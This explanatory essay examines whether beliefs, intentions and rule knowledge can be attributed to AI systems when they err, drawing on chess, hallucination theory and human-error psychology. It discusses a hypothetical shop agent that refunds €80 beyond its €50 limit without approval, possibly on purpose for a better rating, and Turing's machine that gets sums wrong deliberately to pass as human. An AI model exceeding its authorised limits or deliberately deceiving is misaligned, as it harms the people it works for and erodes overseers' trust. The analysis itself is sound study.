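# Attributing mental states and knowledge of rules to AI systems when judging their errors

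## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

To attribute a mental state to an AI system is to say that it believes, intends or knows something. People often do this when a system gets something wrong. They say that a chatbot "thinks" a treaty dates from another year, that a program "forgot" a step, or that a system "knew the rule and broke it". These words come from the way people judge one another. People excuse someone who forgot, teach someone who never understood, and blame someone who knew better. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such words describe anything in a machine.

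*Error* is the neutral word for an output or action that departs from a stated norm of correctness. It does not imply a mind, so it can apply to a kitchen scale.

### Three cases

A chatbot can recite the rules of chess and then break them. In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes asking ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight. ChatGPT said no, and correctly explained that only knights can jump. But in a game a reader had sent Marcus, ChatGPT jumped over a knight with its queen.

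Newer models still propose illegal moves, though how often depends heavily on the position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked several models for one move in each of 1,500 positions. With extended reasoning switched off, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed an illegal move 2.2% of the time in well-known opening positions. It did so 72% of the time in positions the researchers made by scattering pieces at random over the board (subject to some validity checks), although the rules were the same.

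Suppose a language model adds three-digit numbers correctly nearly every time but gets many thirty-digit sums wrong. Its errors on the long sums raise doubt about whether it was adding even when it got the short ones right.

The remaining case concerns an agent, a system that acts as well as writes. A shop puts one in charge of complaints and tells it not to refund more than €50 without a manager's approval. When a customer asks about refunds, the agent states the rule correctly. An hour later it refunds €80 without approval. This example is invented, but Marcus quotes a similar one from Anthropic's account of a trial in which its model Claude ran a small shop. Claude announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a Leiden University textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls such mismatches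 between a model's statements and its actions as an agent the "knowing-doing gap". Using that term assumes that the model knows the rule, which is the point in dispute.

When an AI system errs, it is natural to say "it made a mistake", "it does not understand" or "it knew and did it anyway". These are different claims, but people easily confuse them.

In everyday speech, "it made a mistake" usually means only that there was an error. The position on the board settles that for the queen's jump, a calculator settles it for the sum, and the shop's payment records settle it for the refund. Nobody has to look inside the system. (Psychologists of human error reserve "mistake" for something narrower, a plan that was itself wrong, which is a good reason to prefer "error" for the general case.)

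"It does not understand" is a claim about more than a single error. Someone who says this of the chatbot claims that it lacks something, and should expect more illegal moves wherever the position stops resembling recorded games. For the adding model, the claim would be that it has stored many short sums and has no method for the rest. For the agent, the claim would be that it can produce the sentence about refunds without connecting it to the payment it is about to make, so a customer who asked for a "goodwill credit" might get €80 even more easily. Such expectations can turn out false. If a model played one illegal move in ten thousand, spread over positions of every sort, "it does not understand chess" would describe it poorly.

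Someone who says "it knew and did it anyway" attributes to the system the understanding that "it does not understand" denies. The speaker claims that the system knew the rule, had that knowledge available when it acted, and deliberately broke the rule. Deliberately breaking a known rule is a *violation*. This explanation is at least worth taking seriously for the refund, since an agent with orders to keep customers happy has something to gain by paying. It is less plausible for the chess move, because ChatGPT would have to have registered that the knight was in the way and jumped over it regardless, as a cheat might. It is even less plausible for the sum. Most of the difficulty arises because the record of what a system wrote and did may fit both descriptions equally well.

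This raises three questions. Does comparing an AI system's errors with a person's assume that the system has a mind? How can human error serve as a benchmark for machines when people often get different things wrong? What does it mean to know a rule if a system can state the rule and still break it?

### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. A language model is an artificial neural network: a very large calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write as

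$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1}).$$

After "To be or not to", for instance, the token "be" should get a high probability. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

The software usually draws the token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. This is called *sampling*. Suppose that in some position a model gives 90% of its probability to legal moves and 10% to illegal ones. About one answer in ten will then be an illegal move, even though legal moves had most of the probability every time. A single illegal move is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do.

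The weights come from training. In pretraining, developers feed the network a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The pretrained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its answers. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass an automated check.

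The rules of chess and the refund rule enter this process at different points. The rules of chess, along with records of many chess games, are almost certainly in the pretraining text, and whatever the model retains of them is in its weights. The refund rule is in the instructions, as tokens that the model processes anew each time. A model could handle one kind of rule well and the other badly.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot know or intend anything because it only predicts tokens. Pretraining rewarded predicting the next token, and later training also rewards other things, but a description of what training rewarded is not a full description of what the trained network does. Their objection removes a quick argument against attributing mental states without giving a reason to attribute them.

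Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input to the next calculation, so the model can solve problems that are too long for a single pass through the network, much as a person does a long sum on paper. The effect on chess is large. Pleiss and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed fewer illegal moves in every type of position when they let it reason more. *LLM Chess* (2025), a benchmark in which models play whole games against a weak opponent, also reports a clear gap between models that reason this way and models that do not.

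Inferring the system's motives from its written steps calls for caution. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the logical validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right. If the shop's agent writes "this is over the limit, but the customer is upset" before it pays, that is evidence of a violation, but it is not conclusive.

Van Duijn and colleagues use "agent" to mean a language model plus a *harness*. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the model's instructions, keeps records, operates tools such as a browser or a payment system, and returns the results to the model for the next step. In the refund case, the model writes a request to pay €80 and the harness carries it out. The harness could instead include a line of code that blocks any refund over €50. "The agent broke the rule" may therefore be a complaint about the model or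 about the lack of such a check in the harness.

### Belief, intention and two sorts of knowing

A *belief* is a state of taking something to be so. It can be true or false, and it guides what its holder does, together with the holder's aims. For example, someone who wants milk but believes the shop is shut stays at home. An *intention* is a commitment to doing something. Someone with an intention has settled on what to do, looks for ways to do it, and drops plans that conflict with it. This makes an intention different from a wish. It also differs from a prediction, since someone can fully expect to miss a train without intending to.

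*Knowing that* something is the case requires at least a true belief that is not a lucky guess, though philosophers disagree about what else it requires. *Knowing how* to do something is being able to do it, including in new cases. People often have one without the other. Native English speakers put verbs in the right form without being able to state the rule, and someone who has read a swimming manual may still be unable to swim.

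On this division, ChatGPT's answer about the queen is the sort of evidence people use to credit each other with "knowing that", while the jump counts against its "knowing how". The two go together so closely in experienced human players that nobody would think of testing them separately, and Marcus remarks that no such player would ever try that move. We can safely infer a reliable skill from a person's correct statement because of what we already know about people, but the same inference about a language model needs separate evidence.

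Neither sort of knowledge is enough for a violation. The agent must know that the refund breaks the rule and still intend to make the refund. If language models have no intentions, then no language model has ever violated a rule, even if it has broken many.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system can do from what it does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) illustrates this with one student who gets full marks on a test by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but panics and fails.

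A critic could object that this wording of the distinction assumes a mind from the start, because it relies on the idea of knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf therefore restate it without mentioning knowledge. *Performance* is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. *Competence* is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. One can apply these definitions to a language model without taking a view on its mental life. An *auxiliary factor* is something outside the capacity being tested that makes a capable system fail, such as the panic.

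Suppose a model has a fully general method of addition but gets each digit of the answer wrong one time in a hundred, independently of the others. It will get 97% of three-digit answers right (0.99³) but only 74% of thirty-digit answers (0.99³⁰), so someone who looked only at the long sums might say that it cannot add. Suppose another model has only a huge table of short sums. It would get those sums right, like the student who cheats, but Millière and Rathkopf would deny it competence because the table doesn't help with new cases.

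The chess figures contain a less obvious example, because the overall rate of illegal moves mixes two kinds of error. Pleiss and colleagues counted an answer as illegal if it broke the rules or was not a well-formed chess move. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 30% of all answers were illegal, and 14.4% were malformed. Nearly half of its "illegal moves" were therefore failures to write a move in the required notation, which is different from not knowing how a bishop moves. The researchers also scored the moves in a second notation and report that their findings held, so notation errors alone don't explain the trouble in unfamiliar positions.

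### Erring in opposite directions

*Anthropomorphism* is crediting a system with human traits without adequate grounds, so attributing a belief to a machine on good evidence doesn't count. *Anthropocentric bias* is holding a system to human standards without adequate grounds, and refusing to count a capacity as real because it works differently from the human one.

The same chatbot can lead people into both errors. Someone who hears it explain the queen's move and concludes that it understands chess, because a human who talked like that would, is anthropomorphising. Someone who sees the jump and concludes that it has no grasp of chess at all, because a human who understood even a little would never do that, is making the opposite error. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers guard mainly against the first error, readily suspecting that a good score hides a lack of competence but seldom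 asking whether a bad score hides competence.

Marcus concludes from the chess case that language models never form a proper working model of the board and its rules. His better argument, which does not rest on what a human would do, is that the models play passably in the opening, where they can follow recorded games, but go wrong in the middle of the game, where they cannot. The results of Pleiss and colleagues fit that pattern well. The improvement with more reasoning is harder to reconcile with his "never", since a system with no grasp of the rules should gain little from more time to apply them.

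### What hangs on the diagnosis

The choice between these descriptions matters in practice because the remedies differ. If a system lacks a capacity, its developers can retrain it, typically by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. If it has the capacity but the wording of its instructions interferes, rewriting them may be enough. Van Duijn and colleagues note that changing or reordering a few words in a prompt can change a model's answer. If the system knows the rule and breaks it deliberately, neither remedy addresses the cause, and whoever runs the system has reason to distrust it, give it fewer permissions and supervise it more closely.

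A wrong diagnosis wastes effort or leaves a danger in place. More chess training would do little for answers that fail only on notation. In the shop, the agent may not have connected a "goodwill credit" with the word "refund", in which case one more sentence in its instructions could solve the problem. But if it understood that the limit applied and paid anyway because it expected a better rating from the customer, a clearer rule wouldn't help. A block in the harness would stop the €80 payment in either case, but the manager still wouldn't know how the agent will treat rules that aren't enforced in code.

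## What makes an output an error

A kitchen scale that shows 510 grams for a 500-gram bag of flour is in error only because people want it to show the weight. Its parts obey the laws of physics just as those of an accurate scale do. The true weight is the obvious norm for a scale, but the norm for a program that acquired its behaviour through training is less obvious, because nobody wrote that behaviour down.

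### Turing's two kinds of error

In 1950, a common objection to the idea of a thinking machine was that machines cannot make mistakes. The mathematician Alan Turing thought this objection confused two kinds of error (*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, 1950). An *error of functioning* is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An *error of conclusion* is a false output, such as a false equation or a false English sentence.

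The abstract machines that philosophers often discuss are mathematical objects with no parts that could break. By definition they never suffer errors of functioning, so in that sense they cannot make mistakes, but their output can still be false. Turing points out that a machine in perfect order could type "0 = 1" repeatedly. His other example is a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases, as scientists do. Any such method will sometimes lead to a false conclusion even though every part is working. A language model, which developers fit to a finite body of text, is closer to this machine than to a calculator.

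Errors of conclusion can arise only when the output signals have a meaning. The string "0 = 1" is false when read as arithmetic, but neither true nor false as a pattern on wallpaper. Turing did not specify who has to supply the meaning.

Alan Turing's paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" proposes an "imitation game", in which an interrogator puts written questions to a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In a sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621, which should be 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but he later explains that a machine built for the game would get some sums wrong on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. If such a machine gave this answer, the arithmetic was wrong, but the mistake would help the machine pass as a person.

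### Specifications and faults

Engineers make the norm explicit by writing a specification. Stanley-Marbell, Alaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency*, give definitions that apply to anything from a single circuit to an operating system. Let $f$ be the set of pairs $(i, o)$ such that the system can produce output $o$ from input $i$, and let $f^*$ be the set of pairs that its developers and users accept. The computation is correct if

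$$\forall i, o:\quad (i,o)\in f \;\Rightarrow\; (i,o)\in f^*.$$

A system is correct on an input if every output it can give for that input is one that the specification allows. The specification may allow many outputs for one input. For example, an article has many acceptable summaries. The system may also give different outputs on different runs, as a language model does when the software samples its tokens. A model that gives the right answer to a question 999 times in a thousand is therefore not correct on that question, which is one reason people who test language models report error rates.

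To define a fault, Stanley-Marbell and colleagues split the computation into two stages. In a digital scale, the first stage might turn the weight into a reading in grams, and the second might round that reading for the display. The specification requires the displayed weight to be correct to the nearest ten grams. With a 500-gram bag on the scale, the first stage should produce 500. If interference makes it produce 503, that is a *fault*, but the second stage rounds 503 to 500, so the display is right and the fault is *masked*. If interference makes it produce 507 instead, the display shows 510, and the fault leads to an *error*. Under a looser specification that accepted anything within ten grams, 510 would be acceptable and the same fault would count as masked.

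In one example, replacing 5% of a step counter's motion readings with zeros left the final count close to the original 19. Whether the difference is an error depends on how exact a count the wearer needs.

Stanley-Marbell and colleagues use the word "error" only for bad outputs caused by a fault. Most false statements from a chatbot have no such cause, because the processors correctly carry out the calculation that the weights define. These statements still violate any specification that requires true answers, so it makes sense to call them errors too. Whether an output is an error then depends on the choice of specification, $f^*$. Engineers often take an existing program as its own specification, which sets $f^*$ equal to $f$. By that standard, only a fault can produce an error, so a chatbot running on sound hardware could never err, even if its statements were false.

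### Whether a computer can miscompute

Some philosophers of computing hold a view close to this. Their debate is about *miscomputation*, which means computing something but doing it wrongly.

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classified miscomputations by the levels at which people design and build a system, from the statement of its purpose down to the hardware. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) summarises the scheme. A conceptual error occurs, for example, when an engineer misunderstands what the designer wanted, and a material error when an algorithm implements a specification poorly. Other errors, such as bad syntax, are in the code itself. Operational malfunctions occur when hardware fails while the program runs. Two of the scheme's labels, "mistakes" and "slips", have different definitions in the psychology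 of human error. Only operational malfunctions happen in the machine, while the other errors are made by people before the program runs.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that a copy of a program cannot malfunction. In their example, a programmer wants a program to compute $x \times y$ but inadvertently writes $x + y$. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7 instead of 12. (Given 2 and 2, it returns the intended 4, so a test with those numbers would miss the problem.) They deny that the program malfunctions, because it adds correctly. Every copy does the same, so no copy is defective compared with the others, in the way one screwdriver in a batch might be. They accept that a whole type of program can malfunction, but only in a loose sense, when it has a harmful side effect that a comparable program for the same job would lack. In 2008, for example, a patch for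 the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one that Windows needed to start up, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Every copy of the patch had this flaw, so they attribute it to the design.

By this reasoning, no particular copy of Claude Opus 4.6 malfunctions when it makes an illegal chess move, since all copies have the same weights. The move is still illegal, just as 7 is still the wrong answer to 3 times 4. Floridi and colleagues argue about where to place the blame for a wrong output, and they need a norm from outside the program to call it wrong.

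Dewhurst had already argued that design errors are not miscomputations, because a machine that correctly runs a bad program has computed correctly. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020), he argues that hardware malfunctions are not miscomputations either. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If its sensitivity to voltage drifts, it may turn into an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Given 1 and 0, it outputs 1 instead of 0. Dewhurst agrees that the component has malfunctioned but denies that it has miscomputed. In his view, a computing mechanism follows whatever rule its physical structure embodies, and this structure now embodies OR.

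The argument is consistent, but it lets the rule change whenever the machine does, so the machine can never break it. Dewhurst doesn't object to people using the word "miscomputation" informally. He accepts that they usually mean a mismatch between what a device should do and what it actually does, a distinction drawn by the philosopher Chris Tucker. He rejects the theory that computing always involves representing something, but allows that the word might be apt if that theory were true, since a computer could then misrepresent its surroundings. Both sides can therefore agree that the gate's output is wrong by the designer's plan and right by the gate's present structure. They disagree about which comparison bears on computation as such. Deciding whether an AI system's answer is an error doesn't require settling that dispute, because the answer can be judged against the designer's plan,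 provided that there is one.

### Translating Russia as "Mordor"

In January 2016, Google Translate's Ukrainian-to-Russian translations began to render "Russia" as "Mordor", the enemy's country in Tolkien's novels. They also turned the name of Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, into "sad little horse". The translations matched the language some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In *Miscomputation in software*, Petricek (2017) has an imaginary class of pupils argue about whether this was an error.

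Tau, who thinks of programs as mathematical objects, says that the output was not an error, because Google Translate followed the specification of its learning algorithms. Alpha doubts that anyone specified "run this network on text from the Ukrainian internet". Omega suggests that the real specification was to translate well and accurately, which Tau dismisses as a marketing slogan. The class then considers how Google might have fixed the problem. Beta reasons that if Google only had to delete some text from the training data, the program was sound and had received bad input, but if Google had to change the algorithm, the algorithm was at fault. Epsilon finds it strange that the nature of an error should depend on how someone later fixes it.

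Epsilon's doubt is justified, because the repair may only show which part was easiest to change. Tau is right that the training program did its job, but people were using the translator it produced to find out in Russian what a Ukrainian text said, and "Mordor" didn't tell them. The norm of accurate translation is vague, and nobody could list every translation that satisfies it, but any competent reader could have ruled out "Mordor".

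Buda and colleagues describe the difficulty more generally. They divide a machine-learning system into the training data, the training program, and the resulting model. Engineers specify the training program in detail, but the model has no functional specification of its own because its function emerges from the data. They therefore distinguish errors of design, which lie in the data or the training program, from errors of prediction, in which an output differs from the true answer. Under this scheme, "Mordor" was an error of prediction, and the choice of data was probably an error of design.

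Some also count errors of justification, in which a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs often stood in snow. It would label a wolf in snow correctly. Someone who calls that an error is applying a stricter norm, which covers both the system's answers and how it reaches them.

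Norms can also change in response to what a system does. After Tatsuo Horiuchi retired in 2000, he began to paint pictures with Excel's drawing tools, a use that its specification neither included nor ruled out. The developers later improved the tools and promoted the technique. Buda and colleagues cite this case to argue that a use of software is a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it. That test seems reasonable for what users do with a spreadsheet. But presumably nobody at Google had thought to forbid "Mordor" as a translation, so the test would be too lenient for a translator's outputs.

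### One answer, several norms

A chatbot is subject to more norms than a translator, and these norms can conflict over a single answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew, with just the day and month. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

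The pretraining objective, next-token prediction, applies to the probabilities a model assigns over a large body of text and doesn't judge a single sampled answer, such as "03-07" to a question about a date. A model with no information about the date does best on this objective by spreading its probability over the whole year, so it should sometimes answer "03-07". Many of the tests that developers use to compare models do judge single answers. They typically give one point for the right answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer of "03-07" scores the same as "I don't know".

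The answer "03-07" is wrong when measured against the truth. It has the format the user requested, but it breaks the condition that the model should reply only if it knew. Developers may also publish rules for their models' behaviour, and whether the answer is an error under those rules depends on their wording. A rule against presenting guesses as facts would make it an error, while a rule about politeness would not.

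The verdicts change if the model happens to hit on the right date, as a random guess would about once in 365 attempts.

| Norm | "03-07" | The right date, by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining objective | No verdict on a single answer | No verdict on a single answer |
| Test that rewards only right answers | No points, like "I don't know" | Full marks |
| User's request | Format right, condition broken | Format right, condition broken if the model did not know |
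| Developer's rule against presenting guesses as facts | Error | Error if it was a guess |
| Truth | Error | Correct |

The output alone does not determine which norm should take priority. Someone who wants to send a birthday card cares whether the answer is true, while an engineer checking the training code cares whether it fits the training objective. When the shop's agent refunds €80, it gives the customer what he asked for but exceeds the shop's limit. There is good reason to side with the shop, since it put the agent in charge of complaints and pays for the refunds, but that reason comes from people's roles and money rather than from the output. An error rate therefore means little unless the people reporting it say which norm they applied.

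### False statements as a matter of counting

Once a norm is chosen, many errors can be explained without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Kalai and colleagues do this for *hallucinations*, the plausible false statements that language models produce. They divide all plausible strings of text into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. A model's error rate, err, is the probability that its output falls in $\mathcal{E}$.

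They then compare generating text with an easier task, deciding whether a given string is valid. Half of the strings in this task come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random members of $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can serve as a judge. It accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects the string otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of strings that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Their central result is

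$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta.$$

The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability of the accepted strings under the model and their total probability in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this difference is small after pretraining.

The inequality follows from bounding two kinds of misjudgement. Because the task is an even mixture, twice the misjudgement rate equals the share of errors that the judge accepts plus the share of valid training text that it rejects. The model gives every accepted error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it generates accepted errors at least as often as their share of $\mathcal{E}$. The model's total probability for rejected strings is within $\delta$ of their share of the training text. Each rejected string has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$,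 so the valid ones have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest of the probability given to rejected strings must go to errors.

Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 errors and one valid answer, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has probability 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. This is correct for every false date and wrong for the true one, so the misjudgement rate is one half. Since $\delta$ is zero, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

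Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to judge it well, and the inequality then allows a very low error rate. Because birthdays follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The result does not make falsehoods inevitable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state one, but it would match the training text very poorly, so $\delta$ would be large. Further training could in principle move a model towards answering "I don't know" where it lacks information. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this, because a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero.

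Their mathematics doesn't depend on their comparison of models to students who bluff in exams, though the comparison does sound like a claim about minds. In the proof, being uncertain can mean spreading probability over many answers, and an error is a member of $\mathcal{E}$. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) also avoid mental terms in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. They study algorithms that must generate strings of a language, and prove that for some collections of languages, no algorithm can succeed if it must eventually stop making errors, but one can if errors may continue for ever at a rate of zero.

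Neither theory determines which norm an output must violate to count as an error. Kalai and colleagues let $\mathcal{E}$ be any set of plausible strings, so they must stipulate that it contains falsehoods before they can use the inequality to draw conclusions about hallucination.

### Whether a norm needs a mind

A critic can object that if somebody has to choose $\mathcal{E}$ or $f^*$, then norms come from minds, and without minds there would be no errors. Dewhurst's gate supports the objection, since nothing is wrong with a gate that computes OR unless a designer wanted it to compute AND.

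The objection may be right, but it does not show that the machine has a mind. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues have developers and users supply the specification, and Floridi and colleagues point out that human-made artefacts always have a designer or user in the background. In chess, the norm comes from players, who settled the rules long before language models existed. Turing's errors of conclusion require the output to have a meaning, and people supply that too. A misprinted railway timetable gives a false departure time because passengers know how to read it, even though the paper has no beliefs. Users likewise read "03-07" as a date.

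Some philosophers would also reject the premise that norms come only from minds. A heart that cannot pump is defective although nobody designed it. Gualtiero Piccinini relies on natural functions of this kind in his theory of computing. Coelho Mollo explains in *Against computational perspectivalism* that the theory aims to allow for a difference between correct and incorrect computation. If Piccinini is right, errors can exist without minds, and even if he is wrong, the minds of designers and users are enough to supply the norms.

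Human purposes may not always determine whether an output is an error. Saul Kripke asked whether anything settles which function a machine should compute, and therefore what counts as a malfunction. In Petricek's dialogue, Omega accidentally plays the wrong sample during a club performance and finds that it sounds better. This was an error according to Omega's plan, but perhaps not by any standard for good music. Where nobody's purposes favour one output over another, it is better to say that there is no error than to look for one inside the system.

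Some norms, however, do mention mental states. The request for Kalai's birthday told the model to answer only if it *knew*. The answer "03-07" is wrong, so it breaks that condition whatever the model is like inside, because nobody can know a falsehood. If the model had happened to give the right date, calling its answer an error under the request would require showing that it did not know the date. That would require an account of what it means for a language model to know a date.

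## What comparing AI errors with human errors assumes

Psychologists classify human errors by the mental states involved, distinguishing forgetting from misunderstanding, and both from breaking a rule on purpose. A critic can therefore object that asking whether a chatbot's errors are like a person's already assumes the chatbot has a mind.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a *slip* as performing an action that the person did not intend. He had examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In one example, he means to drive to the fish shop, and the route is almost the same as the one home. If he misses the point where the routes split, he drives home out of habit and arrives without any fish. An observer following the car would see a competent drive home, which is an error only because he intended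 to go to the fish shop.

The psychologist James Reason sets out a fuller scheme in "The Nature and Varieties of Human Error", a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. He asks whether the person intended to act, whether the action went as planned, and whether it had the desired result. If the person did not intend to act, he calls the action involuntary rather than an error. If the action did not go as planned, it was a *slip* if the person carried it out wrongly or a *lapse* if they forgot something. If it went as planned but the plan was inadequate, it was a *mistake*.

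His examples come from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts a kidney patient's dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake. So has a junior doctor who does not realise that kidney patients need an adjusted dose.

Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, treats errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation. A doctor who knows about the adjustment and skips it to save time commits a violation. Her prescription could be identical to the junior doctor's, so nobody could tell the two failures apart by reading it. According to Reason, even a plain omission can occur because the person never planned the step, forgot the intention, left the step out while acting, or failed to notice its absence when checking.

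### The argument that comparison presupposes a mind

The critic's objection can take the form of a short argument:

1. To compare two errors is to place them under one kind.
2. What makes a human error one kind rather than another is what the person intended, believed or knew.
3. So anyone who compares an AI system's error with a person's attributes intentions, beliefs or knowledge to the system.

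Premise 1 is true, but it requires little, because the shared kind can be very broad. A person and a suitcase can both be too heavy for a small aircraft, and comparing their weights does not assume that they are alike in other ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compare people with image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories such as "car" and "dog". They call both "decision makers", a term they use for anything, living or artificial, that implements a mapping from inputs to outputs. "Wrong classification by a decision maker" is a kind that covers the errors of both people and classifiers without mentioning minds.

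Premise 2 holds for slips, lapses, mistakes and violations, but people also sort human errors in other ways. Reason himself says that different classifications serve different purposes, and he also classifies events by severity, from near misses to accidents. Norman knew of classifications based only on outward behaviour, such as omission and substitution, but complained that they do not help to explain the underlying mechanisms and soon become unwieldy. Those are good reasons for a psychologist to want a better classification, but they do not make the behavioural categories incoherent.

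Someone who scores a chatbot's sums needs only a wide sense of "error", a departure from a stated norm. The critic could cite Reason's narrower 1990 definition of error in general, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces. It covers only planned activities that fail to achieve their intended outcome for reasons other than chance. On that definition, nothing without plans can err, so a misprinted timetable could not contain an error. But Reason was defining the subject of a science of human behaviour.

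The conclusion therefore follows only if "kind" keeps the same meaning throughout. Premise 1 is plausible for broad kinds and premise 2 for narrow ones. Someone who says that an AI system made a slip, in Norman's sense, attributes an intention to it, but a person can say that it got more sums wrong than a class of ten-year-olds without doing so.

Calling an AI system's error a "slip" may attribute less to the system than it seems to. Norman explains action by *schemas*, organised bodies of knowledge that direct behaviour, and he equates an intention with the highest-level schema, which activates the lower ones. Suppose the shop's agent writes a plan to check the amount, consult the manager if it exceeds €50, and then pay. If editing that plan reliably changed what the agent did next, the plan would function roughly as an intention does in Norman's account. Skipping the manager would then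 be a slip in his sense, whether or not the agent has intentions in any richer sense.

### Five things to compare

How much a comparison assumes depends on which feature of the errors it concerns.

| What someone compares | Example | What this assumes about the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| How often each errs | The model misses 13% of questions and people miss 29% | It produces outputs that someone can score by the same norm |
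| On which items each errs | Both miss the same questions | The same, with identical items for both |
| What kind of error it is | Both left out a step, or both forgot a step | Nothing more for "left out"; a memory and an intention for "forgot" |
| What caused the error | Both relied on a familiar pattern | Inner states that produce the output, which need not be beliefs |
| Who is to blame | A clerk would deserve a reprimand for this refund | Knowledge and control, if the blame is to fall on the system itself |

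Even a comparison of error rates depends on the answer key. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with a missing word and two possible completions. People chose the right one 71% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so 87% of the time. In one scenario from a follow-up set, some stew is on the table and someone turns on the stove. By the answer key, the stew gets colder because it is not on the stove, but fewer than 1% of participants chose that answer. When the stew was replaced with coffee, 79% did. Since nearly everyone departed from the key on the stew, it is fair to ask whether they reasoned badly or assumed that the cook was about to heat it. A model that answers "colder" is more accurate by the key but may not be better at understanding what people mean.

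### Measuring whether two systems err on the same items

Two systems with the same error rate may fail on quite different questions. Geirhos and colleagues measure the overlap with *error consistency*. They give both systems the same items and record only whether each answer is right. The observed agreement is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement would occur by chance, so they also calculate how much to expect from two independent systems with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$:

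$$\text{expected agreement} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to see how far two raters agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

Suppose a person and a model each err on 10 of 100 items. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they are both wrong on $s$ items, they are both right on $80 + s$.

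| Shared errors | Observed agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Chance would produce one shared error. Eight shared errors give a kappa of (0.96 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.78. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems are equally accurate, kappa is the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently on the rest, to produce that much overlap. A kappa of 0.78 would therefore result if the model copied the person on 78% of the items.

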